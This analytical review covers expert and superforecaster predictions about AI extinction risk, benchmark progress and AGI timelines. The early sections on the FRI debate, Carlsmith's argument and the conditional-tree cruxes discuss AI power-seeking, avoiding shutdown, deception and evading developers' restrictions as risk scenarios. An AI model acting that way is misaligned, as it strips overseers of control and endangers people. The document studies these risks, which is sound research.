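The sceptics mainly argued that many things would have to go wrong, one after another, for everyone to die by 2100. Like the XPT forecasters who gave low estimates, they doubted that an AI would make the effort to kill everyone. Blake pointed out that no society has ever tried to wipe out cockroaches, however much people dislike them. The sceptics also expected developers to find workable safeguards as problems appeared, as they have with other technologies.

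The concerned participants reversed the first argument, saying that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. They relied heavily on instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would benefit from acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Such an AI could kill people as a side effect. They added that researchers had made little progress on alignment and that competition gave companies reasons to be careless.

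Rosenberg and colleagues think the two groups disagreed partly because they reason differently about the future. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps. Sceptics wanted real examples, and there were few in 2023.

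### What did superforecasters make of Carlsmith's argument?

In another exercise that spring, superforecasters assessed one such theoretical argument step by step. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, had divided the case for existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 into six premises. He estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the estimates. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, asked the superforecasters to review his report and do the same. Open Philanthropy paid for the work.

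| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build advanced AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in very damaging ways | 65% | 25% |
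| This goes on until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith that people would build such systems and find them hard to align, but much less confident that the damage would spread far enough to disempower everyone. Similarly, the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration expected powerful AI this century but doubted that it would lead to extinction.

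The superforecasters' six figures multiply to 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%. Each figure is a summary of many people's answers, and multiplying summaries doesn't generally give the summary of each person's own total. The wording of the questions also mattered. In a separate set of questions, superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%, half their figure for the first premise. They gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI arrived by 2070.

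Carlsmith said he had moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he wasn't sure how much to defer to their numbers on long-term questions, where their record is less proven. He also knew beforehand that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower than he did. He compared himself to the experts in the XPT who had kept their estimates after arguing with superforecasters.

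### Which events would raise the forecasters' estimates?

FRI looked for better cruxes in a separate study from May 2022 to October 2023. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. They asked each person to name events that would change their estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100, then events that would change it further if the first ones happened. The answers form a branching diagram, which gives the method its name.

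The researchers turned the interviews into 75 questions. Eight sceptical superforecasters from the adversarial collaboration screened them quickly and then considered a shortlist more carefully. Eleven concerned experts each answered some of the shortlisted questions. On average, the superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.25% and the experts put it at 16.8%. The table shows the factor by which they said each event would multiply their estimates, averaged within each group. A factor below 1 means a lower estimate.

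| Event | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response doesn't noticeably reduce the risk | 2050 | 23 | Not asked |
| AI systems cut many people off from their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 13 | 1.9 |
| After a costly incident, developers or experts conclude that a top lab's AI behaved deceptively | 2030 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
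| Developers shut down an expensive AI after it seeks power | 2050 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Experts judge that extinction-level pathogens will be feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| No AGI exists that passes tests of alignment | 2070 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

The superforecasters again reacted most to actual harm. The 13-fold figure comes almost entirely from one person, who would go from 0.1% to 10%. The others would hardly move on average. The superforecasters may have lowered their estimates in the last row because they thought a world without aligned AGI in 2070 would probably have no AGI at all. The groups are too small to rank the questions reliably, and McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the questions. But they found that their 2030 questions were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular AI questions on public forecasting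 sites.

In early 2024 McCaslin and colleagues went back to seven of the superforecasters and asked them about combinations of four events. The group's estimate of extinction risk would be about 11 times higher if all four happened and would fall to about a third if none did.

Two of the seven superforecasters in this second survey had raised their estimates since July 2023, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The other five had not changed theirs. McCaslin and colleagues say the two may have been reacting to events in those months or to thinking through the scenarios. The group's average rose from about 0.25% to 0.94%, but the two changes account for only half a percentage point of that rise. The rest must come from who answered and how the researchers combined the answers.

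### Have any of the cruxes resolved?

By October 2026 none of the cruxes described here had reached its deadline, so none could have resolved as "no". For the METR question, "no" is the answer that would bring the two groups closer together, and it can't come before the end of 2030. The question about superforecasters changing their minds can't be settled before 2030 either, because it is about their forecasts in that year.

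A "yes" could come earlier, and some of the questions set a low bar. One is whether developers will try to disable an AI system that cost at least $10 million after it shows a single instance of power-seeking. Hacking on its own initiative would count, as would taking steps to evade its developers' attempts to restrict it. The median sceptic gave this a 5% chance by 2030, and the median concerned participant gave it 30%. If it happened, the median sceptic would still put the chance of existential catastrophe at only 0.2%, while the median concerned participant would put it at 30%.

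## Did forecasts of near-term AI capabilities catch up with progress?

Forecasts of what AI systems can do are easier to check than the cruxes from FRI's 2023 debate, because new scores appear almost every time a company releases a model. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, LEAP's panellists forecast AI scores on benchmarks of mathematics, programming, long software tasks and forecasting itself. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress in 2022, and they mostly did so again despite three more years of evidence. On two of the benchmarks, AI systems reached the median expert's forecast for the end of 2030 within about a year.

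### Mathematics

In Wave 1, FRI asked panellists to forecast the best score any AI model would achieve on FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of original problems that mathematicians wrote for the research organisation Epoch AI. The problems are unpublished, and a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. The question covered Tiers 1 to 3, which range from olympiad-level problems to ones that need a specialist. FRI told panellists that the best score in April 2025 was 19%.

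| Forecast of the best score | End of 2025 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 31% | 55% | 75% |
| Experts' 25th to 75th percentiles (medians) | 23–41% | 38–70% | 52–93% |
| Median member of the public | 27% | 38% | 50% |

Superforecasters gave much the same answers as experts. Panellists with low forecasts argued that the fastest progress was over, or that AI companies would run out of good mathematical training data. One mathematician was "deeply skeptical of LLMs ever being able to excel at complex math". Panellists with high forecasts pointed to earlier benchmarks such as MATH, on which the best score rose from 7% in 2021 to 90% in 2024.

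The first of these forecasts looked accurate for a while. Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 29% in August 2025, and that was still the record when Murphy and colleagues published their paper on 10 November, seven weeks before the end of the year.

The forecasts for 2027 and 2030 look much too low, though Epoch has since changed the test. In June 2026 it released a second version of FrontierMath after finding errors in many problems. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, and scores rose across the board. On the corrected Tiers 1 to 3, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro both scored about 87%. That exceeds the median expert's forecast for 2030, four and a half years early. The median expert had given only a one-in-four chance of a score above 70% by the end of 2027.

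Progress looks less dramatic on the old version. LLM Stats' *FrontierMath*, a page that collects published scores, ranks the earlier model GPT-5.4 first at 47.6%, apparently on the uncorrected problems. That is still below the 55% the median expert forecast for the end of 2027. Under FRI's rules, if Epoch changes the problems, FRI will pay for a test on the original April 2025 set. But if the original answer key is wrong, a model loses marks for correct answers, so the official result could understate what AI can do.

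In Wave 3, FRI asked for forecasts of the average score on four benchmarks: FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3, the harder FrontierMath Tier 4, SWE-bench Verified (a coding test) and ARC-AGI-2 (a test of abstract reasoning). The best proprietary models averaged 30% in September 2025. The median expert expected 35% by the end of the year, 50% by the end of 2027 and 70% by the end of 2030.

Progress in mathematics alone has probably pushed the average above the 2027 figure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4 for the company's newest model. In September 2025 the four scores averaged 30%, so they added up to 120 points. If Tiers 1 to 3 contributed 29 points and the harder Tier 4 contributed no more than that, the coding and reasoning tests contributed at least 62. Adding 87 points for Tiers 1 to 3 and 98 for Tier 4 brings the average to about 62%, even if AI has made no progress on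 coding or reasoning since. This assumes that FRI accepts the corrected problems and uses the best model's score on each test.

One panellist in Wave 3 cited an Epoch estimate that scores on coding and maths benchmarks take a bit over two years to rise from about 10% to about 90%. Scores on FrontierMath had passed 10% by April 2025, so at that pace they would be near 90% by the summer of 2027 at the latest. The median expert forecast a lower score even for 2030.

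### Programming

In Wave 4, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked for forecasts of the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming tasks. The median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, FRI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The benchmark's problems change over time, and models may do worse on later sets. But FRI will count the best result, so the answer to the 2026 question is already at least 33%, more than twice the median forecast.

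The miss is smaller than it looks because, as a commenter on FRI's post pointed out, the set had only 15 hard problems. When FRI asked the question, the four best models had each solved one. Together they had solved three, so AI systems as a group could already solve 20%. GPT-5.2 solved five, which added two to the total.

The experts' median forecast for 2026 amounted to solving about two of the 15 problems, one more than the best model had managed. With so few problems, luck has a large effect on scores. A model that solves a fifth of such problems in the long run has about a one-in-six chance of solving five or more out of 15. Several companies were releasing models and the problems changed regularly, so at least one model was likely to get a lucky set. But FRI had asked for the best score, so panellists should have allowed for this.

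A quarter of the superforecasters expected much more, forecasting at least 60%, or nine of 15 problems, by the end of 2030. FRI plans to identify the people who were most accurate on questions like this one and look at what else they believe.

### Software tasks that take hours

Unlike scores on these tests, METR's time horizons aren't capped at 100%. METR gives AI models software tasks, measures how long each takes a skilled human, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds a given share of the time. In Wave 8, FRI asked how long the best model's 80% time horizon would be by the end of 2026, and when it would reach eight hours. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026.

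| Group | Median for the end of 2026 | Median date for 8 hours | Implied growth per year, to the end of 2026 | Implied growth per year, from then to 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 3.2-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 3.4-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 2.7-fold | 1.1-fold |

(The last two columns follow from the medians, counting to the end of each year.)

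On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. This already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and was 18 minutes short of the experts' median. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that more than seven months of 2026 remained.

The experts' median forecast for 2026 implies that the horizon will more than triple in a year. At that rate it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert's date for that is 2030. The medians come from separate questions, but the three-year gap still suggests that many experts expected progress to slow sharply after 2026. Some panellists had said the same about FrontierMath in Wave 1.

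The forecast for 2026 was also low compared with past progress. In Wave 1, a panellist had cited METR's results to argue that time horizons were growing four- to tenfold a year. Murphy and colleagues added that the true rate was probably in that range, but stressed the uncertainty. Even at fourfold growth, a time horizon of 1.5 hours in April would reach about four hours by the end of December.

A forecaster outside LEAP's panel also guessed too low. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reviews predictions made in mid-January, including one for METR's 50% time horizon, the task length at which models succeed half the time. By early March, that prediction already seemed clearly too conservative.

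### When will AI forecast as well as superforecasters?

FRI also runs ForecastBench, a test of how well AI systems forecast. Every two weeks, AI systems answer 500 yes-or-no questions about the future. Software generates half of the questions from databases (for example, whether a swimmer will still hold a world record on a certain date). The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites (for example, whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030). Nobody knows the answers when the systems make their forecasts, so the systems can't have learned them in training.

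The human comparison comes from a single round in July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered an earlier set of questions. Today's models answer different questions, so FRI adjusts the Brier scores for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the Brier score the market price would have received as a forecast, so a negative result means the forecaster did better than the market.

In Wave 5, published in February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked when an AI system would beat the superforecasters' score. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. FRI's own trend line gave an earlier date. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) projected that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.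 It reported that the best model scored 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081, where lower is better, and that AI was improving by about 0.016 a year. A later FRI update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017 and kept the central estimate of November 2026. Matching the superforecasters is slightly easier than beating them, but the median expert's date was four years later than the trend line's.

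FRI's blog post described superforecasters as "the most bullish group on automated forecasting progress". Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), citing the reasons panellists gave in the full report. Many of those who expected an early win for AI also thought it wouldn't mean much. They noted that the human score was frozen in 2024, that many questions reward looking up data on weather, sports or finance, and that FRI tests many AI systems. One wrote that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". Another superforecaster thought beating the median would be very hard, because it takes excellent calibration across many odd kinds of question.

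The objection is partly right. FRI reported the dates accurately, and its post acknowledged that people disagree about the milestone's significance. But the post began by saying that AI would "surpass top human forecasters", when FRI had asked only about one score on one test. If a superforecaster says 2028 because they expect some system to eventually pass a fixed score by luck, we learn little about how capable they expect AI to be.

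### Has AI drawn level?

By the summer of 2026, AI systems and superforecasters had about equal scores on ForecastBench. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from 16 July, reports that AI systems had matched superforecasters on the database questions in May. By July, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall, including entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was also the first AI system known to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On the institute's preliminary leaderboard, which covers only database questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

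"Indistinguishable" is a weak claim when the uncertainty is large, and FRI said the results fitted equality better than an AI lead. Superforecasters were still first overall in early July, according to Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, another company blog post. So it is unclear whether any system has met the condition in the Wave 5 question. If one meets it by the end of 2026, that will be about two years earlier than the median superforecaster predicted and four years earlier than the median expert did.

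Good Judgment replied eight days after FRI's post with *Not So Fast* (2026), which argues that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise as news comes in. The company also doubts that market questions test judgment, since some, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, depend on data anyone can look up.

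Its most serious complaint is that AI systems can score well without forecasting, by copying accurate market prices. For each market question, systems on the main leaderboard receive a market price taken ten days before forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues had found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

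*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum post, works out how much copying market prices affects scores. FRI publishes scores on an index where, as Epoch AI explains, 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess. On 11 August 2026, someone who had submitted the prices shown would have scored 70.9 on market questions. The superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6, so both improved on the prices. FRI's own simple AI models scored about 68 when they saw the price and 51.5, little better than guessing, when they didn't.

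Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the price they saw. After he allowed for the number of tests, none did significantly better, not even Cassi's system or the superforecasters. Taken alone, those two do beat the price. Dominus argues that testing them separately is fair because other people had singled them out before he ran his tests. But FRI singled out Cassi's system because it topped the leaderboard, probably on many of the same questions. Its score may therefore include some luck, as the superforecaster quoted by Good Judgment had predicted.

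The comparison is also limited by the small human sample, since only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved. On those, their average Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100, an advantage of 0.017 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.035). Cassi's advantage over the market on its own questions was 0.022 (0.006 to 0.040), so the two intervals mostly overlap.

Comparing the published index across months can also be misleading. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported a market score of 80.3 for the superforecasters and 75.8 for the best AI system. By August the superforecasters' score had dropped to 75.6, although their forecasts dated from 2024 and hadn't changed. Dominus attributes the drop to the scale, which depends on the difficulty of all the market questions in the pool, because those questions had become harder. FRI plans to question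 superforecasters again in the autumn of 2026, which will update the two-year-old comparison.

### Did the later forecasts improve?

FRI had not repeated its question about any of these benchmarks by Wave 8. A score on 15 programming problems can't be compared directly with the length of a software task, so the waves are only rough evidence of whether panellists had learned from their mistakes.

The progress panellists forecast can be roughly compared with the progress AI had been making. In Wave 4, the median expert expected the best model to solve about one more programming problem in a year. In Wave 8, the median expert expected time horizons to more than double in eight months, which was still slower than the recent trend, and the forecast date for eight-hour tasks implied that progress would then nearly stop. The experts' forecasts had risen mainly because they started from a higher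 score, and there is little sign that the experts had come to expect faster progress from a given starting point.

The superforecasters, who were further off than the experts in 2022, may have revised their forecasts more. As late as Wave 4, FRI found that experts tended to predict more progress when the two groups disagreed. But the superforecasters' dates for ForecastBench and eight-hour software tasks were both two years earlier than the experts'. These are only two questions, and some superforecasters gave reasons for their ForecastBench date that were unrelated to faster AI progress.

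The evidence so far also overstates how often the panel's forecasts were too low. For FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizons, FRI asked the panel to forecast the best result by a certain date. A record can only go up, so a forecast can prove too low long before its deadline but can't prove too high until then. By October 2026, only the forecasts for the end of 2025 had come due, on FrontierMath and on the average of four benchmarks. On FrontierMath, the experts' forecast was only two points above the record in November.

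These results are also not independent. The same few companies' models set most of the records, so a single strong release can make several forecasts look too low at once. A forecaster who expected slow AI progress overall would have been wrong on every question for the same reason.

Two more forecasts are for the end of 2026. The programming forecast of 14% is already too low. The time-horizon forecasts of 3.4 and 3.5 hours will be about right only if no model does much better than the Mythos preview did in May.

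## Did expectations of AI's long-run impact and of AGI's arrival change?

In spring 2026, many of LEAP's panellists gave a second answer to FRI's question about AI's impact on society by 2040. Their answers are the best evidence so far on whether individual forecasters changed their minds about AI's long-run impact. On average, they expected a somewhat larger impact the second time, and superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts.

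FRI also asked when AGI would arrive. It hadn't asked the panel this before, so the nearest comparison is with what other superforecasters said in 2022 about differently defined milestones.

### The Technological Richter Scale

The writer and forecaster Nate Silver proposed the Technological Richter Scale in his book *On the Edge* (2024). It ranks technologies by their impact on society. The scale is roughly logarithmic, so each step up multiplies the impact. FRI used the top six of the ten levels and asked panellists for the probability that AI would be at each one by the end of 2040.

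| Level | Name | FRI's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Technology of the month | A leading brand of windscreen wipers |
| 6 | Technology of the year | The video recorder |
| 7 | Technology of the decade | Credit cards, social media |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity, cars |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture, the wheel, the Industrial Revolution |
| 10 | Epoch-defining event | The rise of humans |

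Two people who expect the same future could choose different levels. Someone who goes by the names might reserve level 8 for one technology in a hundred years, while someone who goes by the examples might allow more than one, since electricity and cars spread at about the same time. FRI also asked about "net" impact, which some panellists may read as benefits minus harms. These ambiguities matter less when the same person answers twice, as long as they read the question the same way both times.

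### How far did the same people move?

From each panellist's probabilities, FRI calculated an expected level. Someone who gives level 6 a 10% chance, level 7 a 30% chance, level 8 a 40% chance and level 9 a 20% chance has an expected level of 7.7. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these averages for people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters:

| Group | Summer 2025 | April to May 2026 | Change |
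|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The forecaster in the example could raise their expected level by 0.2 by moving 20 percentage points of probability from level 7 to level 8. The average superforecaster's revision was equivalent to moving 39 points up one level. This was a substantial change for nine months, and it roughly halved the gap between the superforecasters' average and the experts'.

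The approaching deadline can't explain the rise, since having about 5% less time should have lowered the forecasts very slightly.

The averages don't show how much individual forecasts moved in both directions. FRI found that 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. If these shares describe the 264 experts and superforecasters, about 40 people raised their forecasts by more than one level and about 29 lowered them by that much. Unless those who rose moved much further than those who fell, these large revisions nearly cancelled out, and most of the increase in the average came from people who went up by one level or less.

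Some of this movement is probably noise. Few people remember the exact probabilities they gave nine months earlier for a vague question about 2040, so their answers would differ somewhat even if their views hadn't changed. But this noise should average out over many people. If individual changes roughly follow a bell curve, the shares FRI reports imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels. At most 60 of the 264 were superforecasters, so the standard error would be about 0.12 for their average and 0.06 for the experts'. Each group's shift is around three times its standard error, so the shifts are unlikely to be due to chance.

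The public's average hardly moved, which is rough evidence that people don't simply give higher answers the second time they see the question. Experts and superforecasters probably followed AI news more closely than the public over those nine months, so they may have changed their answers in response to it.

### Which levels gained probability?

FRI found that the share of matched experts who considered level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters' most common choice was level 7 in 2025 (38%) and level 8 in 2026 (43%).

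These changes look larger than the shifts in the averages, partly because a small revision can change which level is most likely. Someone who gave level 7 a 40% chance and level 8 a 38% chance would switch by moving two points from level 7 to level 8. The shares also don't show where the additional experts at level 8 came from. Some may have lowered their forecasts from level 9 or 10.

The average probabilities give a clearer picture, though each one covers everyone who answered that time, so dropouts may have affected them. The 2025 figures come from Murphy and colleagues, and some entries below were calculated by subtraction.

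| Average probability | Level 7 or below | Level 8 | Level 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, summer 2025 | 37% | 31% | 32% |
| Experts, spring 2026 | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | 34.5% | 34% | 31.5% |
| Public, summer 2025 | 57% | 21% | 22% |

The experts' main revision was to move seven percentage points of probability from the lower levels, four to level 8 and three to the top two. They became more confident that AI would be at least as important as electricity, but their probability of something like another Industrial Revolution barely rose.

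We should expect roughly this if AI's present impact grew over those nine months. Once a technology has changed society as much as social media has, it is very unlikely to end up at level 5 or 6 by 2040. Forecasters can therefore rule out the low levels without raising their expectations of how far AI will go in the long run.

### What reasons did they give?

In the summer of 2025, panellists explained their forecasts in writing. Those explanations show which beliefs would have had to change for a panellist to give a different answer later, but not why anyone's answer changed.

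Panellists disagreed partly about how much impact AI had already had. Most of those with high forecasts thought AI had already passed levels 5 and 6, and many put it at level 7 because of its use in fields such as medical imaging and software. Some thought rich countries had already reached level 8, citing AI's effects on geopolitics, energy planning, education and medical research. Panellists with low forecasts often put current AI at level 5 or 6, and one described it as "like a super-Google search".

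Panellists also disagreed about how quickly society would adopt AI. Those with high forecasts pointed out that people had adopted it much faster than earlier technologies. A panellist with a low forecast replied that integrated circuits took about 15 years to change electronics, and computers took about 25 years to have a comparable effect. Others added that the top levels would require changes in politics, regulation and culture as well as technical breakthroughs.

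The main argument for a low forecast was about bottlenecks. When one part of an economy becomes more productive, the parts that haven't improved matter more. One panellist noted that if global trade grew dramatically, a blockage in the Suez or Panama Canal would become much more expensive. The panellist suspected that thousands of such bottlenecks existed and would become visible only when AI had sped up everything around them. Panellists with low forecasts expected shortages of energy, chips and production capacity to be among the most important.

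Many panellists, however, considered intelligence a special case because AI could help to improve AI, removing its own bottlenecks so that progress would build on itself. One thought that a technology able to replace human labour in most fields might force societies to adopt a new economic system, as industrialisation had helped bring in capitalism, and that this would put AI at level 9.

New benchmark results are relevant to only some of these arguments. By the spring of 2026, panellists who had doubted that AI could do useful work had good reason to revise their forecasts, but those who expected power grids and regulators to hold AI back had much less reason to, since a model's progress in maths doesn't increase the electricity supply. This may be why many forecasters were surprised by AI's progress but changed their expectations for 2040 only slightly.

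Level 10 covers any event that alters the fate of the planet, including both human extinction and an end to scarcity, so a higher level doesn't mean a worse future. In the same wave, FRI found that 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public. Superforecasters, who had raised their estimate of AI's impact the most, were therefore also the most optimistic about it. However, 50.9% of superforecasters and 68.4% of experts thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

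### When do they expect AGI?

In Wave 8, FRI defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The comparison is with how well people did these tasks in 2025. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

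The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. FRI then asked them when this would happen, assuming it did. The median expert said 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047.

It would be easy to misread these dates as meaning that experts think there is an even chance of AGI by 2050. They assume that the panel will agree at some point this century, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance. Multiplying the two gives approximate overall probabilities:

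| By | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures, the overall probability reaches 50% in about 2057, seven years after the headline date. (This is only a rough guide, because multiplying two medians doesn't necessarily give the median of each person's own product.)

The definition is also in some doubt, because the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) gives two versions in the same post. The definition above is in the main text, but a footnote says that AGI arrives when a commercial system outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". Neither version is clearly stricter. The best human in a field is harder to beat than someone at the 90th percentile, but the footnote doesn't require success in every occupation and sets no limit on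 cost. An AI that beat the best humans at almost all non-physical work but couldn't do a trial lawyer's job might meet the footnote's definition and fail the main one. The main text's version has the precise thresholds that FRI normally uses in its questions, so it is probably closer to what panellists saw, and the comparisons below rely on it.

Even with the superforecasters' shorter timelines, the panel expected AGI much later than the most confident AI company leaders did. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in August 2025 that something we could reasonably call AGI might arrive in five to ten years, according to Murphy and colleagues. The median expert's answers imply a probability below 20% that AGI will arrive by 2035, the end of that period. But Hassabis wasn't using FRI's definition, and his date was for AGI itself, whereas FRI's panellists had to allow time for most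 of the panel to be convinced that it had arrived.

Experts gave AI a 35% chance of being at level 9 or 10 on the Richter scale by the end of 2040, but only about a 20% chance of being recognised as AGI by 2039. The comparison is inexact because one figure is an average and the other comes from medians, but at least some experts seem to think AI could match the Industrial Revolution's impact without outperforming professionals in every desk job, or before most of the panel agreed that it had.

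### Do superforecasters expect AGI sooner than in 2022?

FRI had asked superforecasters about advanced AI several times during and just after the XPT, using definitions that differed from each other and from the one in Wave 8. The 2022 figures are from Hadshar.

| Asked | What counts | Superforecasters' median answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | One system passes four tests, including a two-hour Turing test and coding interview problems | Even chance by 2060 |
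| 2022 | Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050, 74.8% by 2100 |
| November 2022 to February 2023 | Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or transforms the world as much | 13% by 2070 |
| April to May 2026 | Most LEAP panellists agree that AGI exists | About 40% by 2047, 80% by 2100 |

The Bostrom question is the closest match to the one in Wave 8, because in both, forecasters had to predict when someone else would decide that AGI existed. The probability for 2100 hardly differs, at 74.8% in 2022 and 80% in 2026, but the probability for mid-century roughly doubled. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that superforecasters were already fairly confident that AGI would come this century and now expect it sooner.

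However, that difference of about 20 percentage points could come entirely from the wording. A straight line between the Bostrom figures for 2050 and 2100 gives about 42% for 2070. Within months, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance that AI would be able to replace human labour by 2070, so changing the definition had moved the estimate by nearly 30 points. More people answered the second question, but the first set of answers was almost identical when Hadshar restricted it to people who also took the later survey.

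The question about the four tests offers a way around this problem, because those tests look easier to meet than FRI's 2026 definition. An AI system that could outperform 90% of professionals in every office job could almost certainly answer questions across many fields and solve interview-level programming problems. If superforecasters now expect the harder milestone earlier than they once expected the easier one, their timelines must have shortened.

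Superforecasters probably expect AGI sooner than they did in 2022, though the estimated dates are only a few years apart. If their 2026 forecasts have the same spread as the experts', their overall probability of AGI would reach 50% in about 2055, five years before the date they gave for an easier milestone in 2022. The true revision would be larger than five years, because the 2026 definition is harder to meet and includes the time it takes to convince the panel.

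This argument has two weak points. First, the four tests aren't strictly easier, since an AI system could be an excellent accountant and still fail a Turing test, perhaps because its developers had trained it not to pose as human. Second, the two groups of forecasters are different. The standard deviation of the superforecasters' estimates shrank by 38% over the course of the XPT, so their median of 2060 was partly a product of their team discussions, which LEAP doesn't have. Some people may have been in both groups, but comparing the two medians can't show that any one person changed their mind.

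The same comparison is inconclusive for experts. In 2022, the nine AI experts' median date for the four tests was 2046. LEAP's much larger group of experts reached an overall probability of 50% in about 2057, for a milestone that was probably harder. These results are consistent with experts' timelines staying the same or becoming a little shorter or longer.

The comparison is weakest for the economic definition of transformative AI, because the two forecasts are about different outcomes. In the survey after the XPT, superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance of economic growth above 15% in some year before 2070. In 2026, they gave AI a 31.5% chance of reaching level 9 or 10 by 2040. The Industrial Revolution is one of the examples for level 9, but it never produced growth anywhere near 15% a year. A superforecaster could therefore expect AI to match it and still think growth above 15% very unlikely.

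Another result from 2022 suggests that the change was much smaller. The researcher Ajeya Cotra had built a model of when developers would be able to afford enough computing power to train transformative AI, which she defined as software with at least as profound an impact as the Industrial Revolution. When FRI put some of the superforecasters' 2022 forecasts into her model, it gave about a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and a median arrival date of around 2080. The 20% is much closer to the 31.5% for 2040 than the 3.8% was. But most of the model's assumptions were Cotra's, so no superforecaster made this forecast.

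The difference also did not arise entirely between LEAP's first and eighth waves. By the summer of 2025, Murphy and colleagues had already found that superforecasters' expectations for level 9 or above lay between the public's 22% and the experts' 32%. If superforecasters did revise their expectations substantially after 2022, at least part of that revision came before LEAP began, when nobody was asking the same people the same question.

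## Did their estimates of AI catastrophe and extinction change?

Superforecasters' estimates of AI catastrophe seem to have changed little, although they now expect AI to have more impact than they did in 2025 and probably expect AGI sooner than they did in 2022. In the spring of 2026, the median superforecaster on LEAP's panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.4%, compared with 2.13% in the XPT. The median expert on the panel said 5%, compared with 12% among the XPT's AI experts. But FRI hadn't asked LEAP's panellists this question before, and most of the experts had not been in the XPT, so the experts' median could have fallen without anyone becoming less worried.

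There is even less evidence about extinction. No published study appears to have asked the XPT's participants, as a group, the tournament's extinction question since early 2023.

### What LEAP's panel said about catastrophe

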